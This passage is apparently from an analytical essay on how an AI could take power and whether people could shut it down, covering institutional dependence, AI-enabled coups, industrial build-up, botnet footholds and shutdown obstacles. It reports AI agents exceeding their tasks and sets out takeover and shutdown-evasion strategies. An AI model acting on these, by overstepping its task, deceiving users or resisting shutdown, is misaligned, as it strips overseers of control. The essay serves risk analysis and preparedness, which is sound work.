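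Network defences would not help this ministry, because nobody broke in. Bollinger and colleagues consider this danger more urgent than an AI's escape, since today's AI systems already have the abilities it requires. As a small-scale precedent, they cite an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They also cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts and found 698 credible incidents of behaviour such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. People are more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one, so these figures don't measure how often AI systems misbehave.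 They are evidence that AI systems in ordinary use sometimes go beyond what people asked for, but not that any of them has become impossible to remove.

The ministry could still switch its AI off if it accepted a few very bad months. To turn institutional compromise into a takeover, the AI would have to make shutdown impossible as well as disruptive. Bollinger and colleagues suggest this could begin when an authorised AI starts acquiring money or computing power that nobody gave it. It would then resemble an escaped AI and start leaving traces that outsiders could detect.

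Governments have so far given AI wide access but little final authority. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million staff. Albania went further, at least in name, when it made an AI system called Diella its minister for public procurement in September 2025. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in defence and other sensitive government work. The danger would be better measured by how long an institution could do its job after switching its AI off than by how many people use it, since three million people could stop using a chatbot tomorrow with little harm.

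The most serious objection to the gradual story is that people in it hardly react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that Kulveit and colleagues include many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow them down. Real societies contain unions, parties and protest movements. They also respond to what people believe, whether or not it is true. For example, depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control to AI could cause a major social conflict, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", long before any AI was able to take control.

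Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They argue that people might see what was happening and still fail to stop it, because any company or country that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. A government with advanced AI might also detect and shut down protests before they grew. This reply is most convincing late on, when the state no longer needs its citizens. Jedlička's objection is stronger while dockworkers can still close a port, so much depends on whether people resist before or after AI has replaced them. Even an early conflict might not help them, since a government frightened of a foreign rival or its own public might hand over even more to AI.

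### Human allies

An AI could get power faster by working with a few people who already have some, or who want it. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who co-wrote the report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), explained the danger in AXRP episode 46 (2025). In a military coup, officers seize the government by force. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. Both kinds need many people to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so many parts of society were unwilling to go along with it.

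Davidson thinks AI could loosen this constraint in two ways. A group that controlled the most powerful AI, and denied it to everyone else, could outmanoeuvre its opponents. The group could also use AI to replace officials and soldiers who would not cooperate. Looking at how coups work without AI helps show how many people such a group would still need.

Political scientists disagree about what decides whether a coup succeeds. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) contrasts two of the main theories. Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups first appeared in 1968, treats a coup as something like a battle, which the faster, more secretive and better-informed side will probably win. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), treats it as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. In Singh's account, officers fear being on the losing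 side and starting a civil war, so they tend to back whichever side they expect other officers to back, even if they would prefer the other side.

Some simple algebra shows how far this can go. Suppose that being on the losing side costs an officer L, whichever side that is, and that helping plotters the officer dislikes costs a further d. If the officer thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, the expected cost of joining is (1 − p)L + d, while the expected cost of staying loyal is pL. Joining is the cheaper choice when

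p > ½(1 + d/L).

If d is 40 per cent of L, the officer joins once the coup seems more than 70 per cent likely to succeed. So an entire army that dislikes the plotters could end up supporting them because each officer expects the others to.

This is why coup plotters rush to seize broadcasters. Singh explains in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed* that the announcement is meant to convince soldiers that the plotters have already won. All the soldiers hear it at the same time, so each knows what the others have heard. If the announcement works, Davidson thinks the support of a tenth of the army might be enough, since the rest only have to stay passive. Similarly, plotters could win if 10 per cent of AI systems were secretly loyal to them and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

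### What the record of coups supports

Coups succeed about half the time. Singh counted 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counted 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. It also confirmed that coups led by the military's top ranks are much more likely to succeed than those led by middle or lower ranks.

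Singh's explanation is that generals find it easier to make a coup look like a done deal. But as Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, points out, generals may also simply have more force at their command. Success rates by rank can't settle which explanation is right, so the details of individual coups matter. Five failures are especially informative:

| Attempt | What the plotters had | What went wrong |
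|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1936 | More than a thousand soldiers and much of central Tokyo | The emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down |
| Germany, 1944 | Officers who assured others that the whole army had joined | Hitler survived, and the radio said so |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side | Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters |
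| Turkey, 2016 | Tanks and major broadcasters | President Erdoğan reached the nation through a phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks |
| Venezuela, 2019 | Opposition leader Juan Guaidó and a few low-ranking soldiers | No generals stood beside Guaidó, who made the announcement on Twitter at dawn |

The Soviet case is the best evidence for Singh, because the stronger side lost. The coup's leaders became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on parliament at the last moment. The German and Japanese cases are harder for Singh to explain, because he gives little weight to ideology. Orbach argues that devotion to Hitler and to the emperor limited what any announcement could achieve. The algebra allows for this, since an officer whose devotion makes d larger than L will not join even if the coup seems certain to succeed.

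*#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, raises a similar doubt about Singh's account of a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. Singh says the attempt nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled what people heard, but it collapsed when loyal officers arrested them. In Turkey, the plotters held major broadcasters and still couldn't convince people that they had won. Singh's theory seems right about why passive soldiers matter, but it may exaggerate how easily plotters can make them passive. Singh also says that coups rarely if ever succeed in well-established democracies, though nobody is sure why (Democracy Paradox, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, 2022).

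Success in these data also means much less than takeover does. According to *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson 2016), Singh counts a coup as successful if the new government lasts at least a week. The officer who seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 lost it to other officers eight months later, and the people who make a coup possible by changing sides can usually do so again.

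The history of coups gives some support to the idea that controlling a few points can decide who rules, but those points are decisive because of how people respond to them. Several generals on camera can bring over an army because thousands of soldiers will draw conclusions from seeing them there. An AI that had persuaded the generals might not need to hack the broadcaster or the defence ministry, and hacking every computer at both would not by itself win the generals' support.

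Automation could change this, because a robot does not worry about being on the losing side. Davidson notes that under present US law it might be legal to build military robots that simply obey the president. Whoever controlled the robots' software would control the force directly, making the software the kind of decisive asset that the hardened-target argument is about. According to Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, by far the most important precaution against coups is to keep the army, paramilitary forces and other security organisations entirely separate. A country would lose much of that protection if all its forces ran on one company's AI, because a single hidden loyalty could affect them all.

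If human plotters used AI to seize a country and stayed in charge, the result would be a dictatorship but not an AI takeover. The plotters would have strong reasons to keep the ability to switch the AI off, and this is probably the best objection to treating human allies as a route to AI power. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* replies that people who stage such a coup have to trust the AI to seize power for them and can't easily use other people to control it, so a misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. The commenter concedes that if the AI did hand over power, that would be evidence that its developers had aligned it well. The reply is strongest when the plotters have replaced their soldiers and officials with AI, because those people could have helped them resist it.

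### Building an industry of its own

An AI that ruled through officials or generals would have to keep them on its side. It could eventually do without them if it had its own power stations, factories and robots. These would give it hard power and the means to keep its machines running, which is why the AI in AI 2027 spends so long building an industrial base.

Until it was complete, the AI would depend on people in ways that hacking couldn't fix. If a tenth of its working chips failed every year (an invented rate) and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in less than seven years. To replace them, it would need a chip factory and suppliers of that factory's chemicals, machine tools and spare parts. Solar panels need less attention than a gas-fired power station, but a data centre running on them would still need batteries, transformers and cooling equipment, all of which wear out.

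Nobody knows how long this dependence will last, and Cotra's and Lee's estimates are decades apart. The fastest scenarios require far more robots than are made today. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, while AI 2027 has its AI making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about 22 times the 2024 rate. Today's industrial robots are also mostly fixed arms that repeat a few movements, so they could not repair a power station however many there were.

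Once capable robots could build more of themselves, the time needed would depend mainly on how fast they doubled. An AI that started with 100,000 robots and doubled the number every year would have about 100 million after ten years. If the number doubled every three months, it would reach that total in two and a half years. Either way, people would have some time to react. But the doubling might not begin for decades if Lee is right about the unwritten knowledge behind chipmaking.

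Factories are hard to hide and easy to seize. An AI can copy itself to another computer in hours, but it can't copy a steelworks that way. It might avoid this problem by building openly, with permission, as in AI 2027, or a friendly government might protect the site. Either way, the AI would need authority or allies first, so this route is less independent than it first appears. It avoids hardened computer systems only if people let the building continue until they can no longer stop it.

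In some scenarios the AI disables its opponents instead of capturing their assets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experts expect sufficiently advanced AI to let its owner neutralise every rival's defences at little cost. An AI that used such means against all of humanity would then have to survive without human workers, so it would need the industrial base first.

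### Would ordinary footholds still help?

Ordinary footholds might hurt an AI more than they help it if people already trust it with important work. Its employer supplies money and computers, and much of the information it wants is already in the files it works with. If anyone traced a hacking campaign to it, it could lose all of that and be shut down, like OpenAI's research model after the attack on Hugging Face.

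Footholds would earn an AI too little money to build its own factories. A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion. The 911 S5 botnet earned roughly $22 million a year, and at that rate paying for one factory would take about 900 years. Even the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit would cover less than a tenth of the cost. Footholds might give the AI useful designs, but not the workers' unwritten knowledge.

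Footholds seem most useful to an AI looking for human allies. Plotters usually have to guess who would support them, because asking the wrong person could get them arrested. An AI that could read the private messages of a country's officers and politicians, or of their families and assistants, might learn who was ambitious, who was in debt and who already hated the government. Much of this information would be on ordinary phones, outside any defended network. The AI would still have to win these people over, and they might report it.

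Footholds are less useful for influencing a whole army. Singh told GZERO Media that a viral tweet reaches about 2 per cent of a population over five days, whereas a broadcast reaches the entire military at once. Thousands of hacked accounts would have the same weakness as the tweet, because a soldier who saw their messages would not know whether other soldiers had seen them. An AI that controlled millions of phones might be able to send everyone the same message at the same moment, but people would have good reason to disbelieve it once they realised their phones were compromised.

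Shutting down the phone network might be more effective. Erdoğan used a phone to rally the country against the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, and the plotters might have done better if the network had been down that night. A broad attack could plausibly cause an outage of a few hours or longer, and a few hours can be enough in a coup, when officers are deciding which side will win. But the outage would help only someone who already had soldiers in the streets.

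## Could people take the systems back?

An AI takeover has to last, whereas a few hours of disruption may be enough for a coup. Whether people could take the systems back would depend on how soon they noticed and where those systems were.

### A simple infection model

A model borrowed from the study of infectious disease gives a first answer for scattered machines. Let I be the share of vulnerable machines that an attacker holds. Each hacked machine would infect β others a day if all its targets were clean, but only a share 1 − I of them are. Owners clean hacked machines at a rate γ. The hacked share then changes at the rate

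βI(1 − I) − γI.

The infected share, I, stops changing when new infections and clean-ups balance, at I = 1 − γ/β. If the clean-up rate γ is larger than the spread rate β, the infection shrinks from the start and dies out.

Suppose β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.1 per day, so a machine stays hacked for ten days on average. The attacker ends up with 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 80 per cent of the machines. If people then raise γ to 0.6, the attacker's share falls towards zero, taking about four weeks to drop from 80 per cent to 1 per cent and another three months to reach one machine in a million. If they clean machines only four times as fast as before, raising γ to 0.4, the attacker keeps 20 per cent indefinitely.

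In the model, cleaned machines can be hacked again, but only at the same rate as before. In reality, owners may fix the flaw, which protects the machine afterwards, but an attacker may adapt and find a new one, which raises β again. Clean-up might also slow as the infection grows, because people need working computers to organise it.

The model also treats all machines alike, although some can't be cleaned. If 5 per cent of machines couldn't be cleaned, they would keep reinfecting the rest. Even with γ at 0.6, about 12 per cent of the other machines would be hacked at any time. A fairly small number of these uncleanable machines could therefore sustain the kind of persistent botnet Amodei describes.

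### How fast do people clean up?

Real clean-ups have been far slower than the one in the example. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied Conficker, a program that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. Microsoft had already released a fix, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. Companies and researchers soon cut most infected machines off from the criminals controlling them. Even so, the number of infections in most countries kept growing until around the end of 2010, and nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

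In the median country, infections eventually fell by 37 per cent a year. That is about 0.13 per cent a day, compared with roughly 10 per cent a day in the last stage of the model's successful clean-up. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect. Infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP machines.

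Conficker is weak evidence about how people would act in an emergency. Its operators had abandoned it, so internet providers may have seen little reason to press customers to remove it. They would probably try much harder if hacked machines were disrupting hospitals. Conficker is better evidence that some owners are very hard to reach. Asghari and colleagues tried fitting standard epidemic models to the data but decided against them, partly because clean-up rates are unlikely to stay constant for six years. The simple model is useful for seeing which factors matter, but it can't predict how long a real clean-up would take.

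Police and security companies have been more successful at taking botnets away from their operators than at cleaning the infected machines. In July 2026, the FBI and Google took down the NetNut proxy network (Poireault, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, 2026). The following month, American and European authorities disrupted Sality, a botnet active since 2003. At its peak, Sality gave its operator access to as many as a million machines (The Brussels Times, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, 2026).

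The Sality botnet lasted so long because it had no central server to seize. Its machines passed information to one another, partly through well-connected "super peers". The security company CrowdStrike fed false information into the machines' lists of super peers, which cut more than 15,000 machines off from each other and from the operator, according to Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. The earlier network mathematics suggests that defenders who clean machines at random may have to clean nearly all of them to break up such a network. CrowdStrike broke up Sality by attacking the connections, before anyone had cleaned the machines.

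Dismantling the botnet took years, though. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that Europol dates the police work to 2017. Nobody has been arrested, and the operator may try to rebuild.

The same approach could help against an AI that controls a mass of hacked cameras and routers, because those devices do nothing useful without instructions. It would help less against computers that each run a copy of the AI, since a copy can keep working alone. Defenders would have to find and stop those computers, but there would be far fewer of them.

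### Who can switch off a data centre?

If an AI is running in one known building, people could switch the building off and shouldn't need to clean any systems. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, found that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. The paper describes six steps for stopping an AI and puts cutting grid power last because it is the costliest and least precise.

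| Step | Who must act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The AI's developer or the company using it | Nobody may be watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the AI and cancel its access | Developer or cloud provider | Nobody may have a full list of its accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Some copies may be on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time |
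| 5. Force others to disconnect its networks | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many private firms must act, under untested or unsuitable legal powers |
| 6. Cut grid power | Power company, grid operator and government | Backup power on site, slow legal procedures, or computers abroad |

Nobody wrote electricity law with a rogue AI in mind. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI might be running somewhere else.

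Colgan and colleagues consider a power cut a weak last resort because data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. They think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts if the companies involved won't act voluntarily.

In their main example, which is fairly modest, a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for hacking work and runs it in a shared data centre. The model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and its developer has no way to turn it off. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. Their finding therefore matters most early on, when the danger is still small enough for officials to wait for a judge. Unfortunately, that is also when a shutdown would do the most good with the least disruption.

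The six steps for stopping an AI could all fail for the same reason, as targets that share a flaw can. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI might mislead or pressure the people responsible for several of them.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on and could stop the work without outside help. The later steps would matter if an AI's developer were unwilling or unable to do that.

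### Physical attack and deterrence

A large data centre can't move, and it depends on cooling equipment, power lines and cables that an armed force could destroy quickly. Backup generators would not protect it from such an attack. In 2021 an accidental fire was enough to destroy a data centre in Strasbourg belonging to the French company OVHcloud, and it knocked millions of websites offline.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base a theory of deterrence on this weakness. They expect states to see a rival's attempt to dominate through AI as a threat to their own survival, whether the rival keeps control of the AI or loses it. Each state could respond with sabotage, from secretly disrupting the training of a model to bombing the data centre. If every government knows this, none should attempt to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI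 Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see what happens inside them, and making clear in advance how a confrontation would escalate.

This would be a serious problem for an AI that relied on a few large clusters. Even if the AI won over its own government, a foreign government might still destroy the clusters. But the foreign government would have to notice the danger and be willing to act. If the clusters belonged to a nuclear power that still trusted the AI, bombing them could start a nuclear war. The AI in AI 2027 has this protection, since American officials believe it is helping them against China.

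Deterrence also works better against a deliberate grab for power than against an accident, because a government that doesn't realise it is losing control of its AI won't think to change course. Fear of sabotage might still make it more careful beforehand.

### Stopping scattered copies

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward, as a technical matter, to shut down an AI that is only in data centres. They aren't sure that an AI that has spread widely over personal computers could be shut down at all, because people would first have to find the machines, which could be effectively impossible.

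The same gap appears in their ratings of how ready various controls are. They see no technical hurdle to monitoring or restricting AI chips in data centres. They give monitoring or restricting consumer computers their lowest rating, which is for measures that lack even a working prototype. To slow an AI's spread, they suggest that cloud companies, financial services and online job sites check their customers' identities. These checks could work fairly well against an AI that needs to rent chips, but would do nothing about home computers it had already hacked.

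The last resorts that Barnett and colleagues mention are shutting down parts of the power grid, using electromagnetic weapons and releasing cyberweapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three extreme measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect.

| Option | Why it might fail | Cost to society |
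|---|---|---|
| Exploding nuclear weapons in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Buildings shield the computers inside them | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the global internet | It has too many routes and owners, in too many countries | Disruption of banking, public safety, transport and infrastructure |
| Releasing specialised AI that deletes the rogue AI or competes with it for computers | It is unproven, and strict human control might make it too weak | Less damage, unless people lose control of this AI too |

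Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear explosions to cover the mainland United States with strong electromagnetic pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. The pulses might also hurt people more than the AI, since people would need electricity and communications to fight whatever was left of it.

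An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise this without the internet. The infection model gives a rough idea of how long that might take. If a shutdown stopped all spread (β = 0) and owners kept cleaning machines at the original rate of 0.1 per day, the hacked share would take about six weeks to fall from 80 per cent to 1 per cent. If people then reconnected everything without fixing the flaws, the share would be back to 40 per cent in 11 days. A shutdown is therefore worthwhile only if people use the time to fix the flaws or find the computers that the AI is running on.

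Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is reliable, though specialised AI looks relatively promising. One reason is that defenders could give their AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on whatever computing power it could find on scattered machines.

### Harder to remove, but weaker

Spreading its chips over many sites can make an AI more likely to keep some of them but less likely to keep them all. Suppose an AI is using 100,000 chips, and people have a 90 per cent chance of shutting down any given site within a month. (Both numbers are invented.) If all the chips are at one site, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of losing them all and a 10 per cent chance of keeping them all. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and finding one site doesn't help people find the others, the AI is almost certain to keep some chips, but probably only about 10,000.

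The average number of chips left is the same in both cases. Small sites might be harder to find than a large one, which would help the scattered AI, but slow connections between them would make its chips less useful for training a better model. Scattering is therefore a good choice for an AI that only needs to survive, but a bad one for an AI that has to defeat opponents with millions of chips.

The Sality botnet, for example, survived for 23 years but gave its operator very little power. CrowdStrike estimates that its main source of income brought in at least $150,000 over roughly the last eight of those years, about enough to support one criminal with few expenses. The botnet may have had other income, and a capable AI would surely make better use of the infected machines.

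People also don't need to remove every copy to prevent a takeover. If people still run their governments, armies and largest data centres, a few thousand remaining copies might be a permanent problem without being in charge. These copies would be more dangerous if a stronger AI later escaped and joined them, as in the Rogue Replication Timeline.

Vermeer assumes the worst combination, an AI that is both spread around the world and an immediate threat to humanity. Ordinary footholds could let an AI spread that widely, but they probably wouldn't make it a threat on that scale.

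### Would people pay for a shutdown, and how early?

Governments sometimes accept the harm a shutdown causes when they feel threatened. In 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access in the country for about five days during mass protests. It restored access while the protests were still going on, and the president resigned just over a week later. A six-week worldwide shutdown would do far more harm, and governments would have to agree to it over the objections of their own hospitals and banks.

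They probably wouldn't agree to it if the AI were only stealing money and renting servers. They would be more likely to tolerate such an AI, as the world tolerated Sality. They would be more willing to agree if the AI were visibly killing people, but by then less drastic measures might no longer work. Switching off one cluster at the first sign of trouble might lose a company some money and embarrass it, but the evidence would be weakest at that point, and the company itself would be judging that evidence.

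In the infection model, a late alarm would leave little time. With the original numbers, an infection that starts on one machine in a million takes 23 days to reach 1 per cent of machines, but only another 11 days to reach 40 per cent. An alarm at 1 per cent would therefore come after two-thirds of the available time had gone, although 99 per cent of machines were still clean.

People would also have to work out what was attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. RAND reports that about a week passed in the game before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A small infection in the model would grow about 16-fold in that time. Real investigations can take longer. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to realise what its own agents were doing.

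An employer that has trusted an AI with important work would have to recognise the danger while it could still manage without the AI. Counting infected machines would not show how close it was to losing that ability. The defence ministry in the earlier example lost it within six months, though no foothold had appeared on any network.

Preparation could make an early response less drastic. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to have fast, flexible containment measures ready. Vermeer argues that if countries planned together before a crisis, they could each take smaller, local measures at the same time. Without such plans, one government might have to choose between a global shutdown and nuclear explosions in space.
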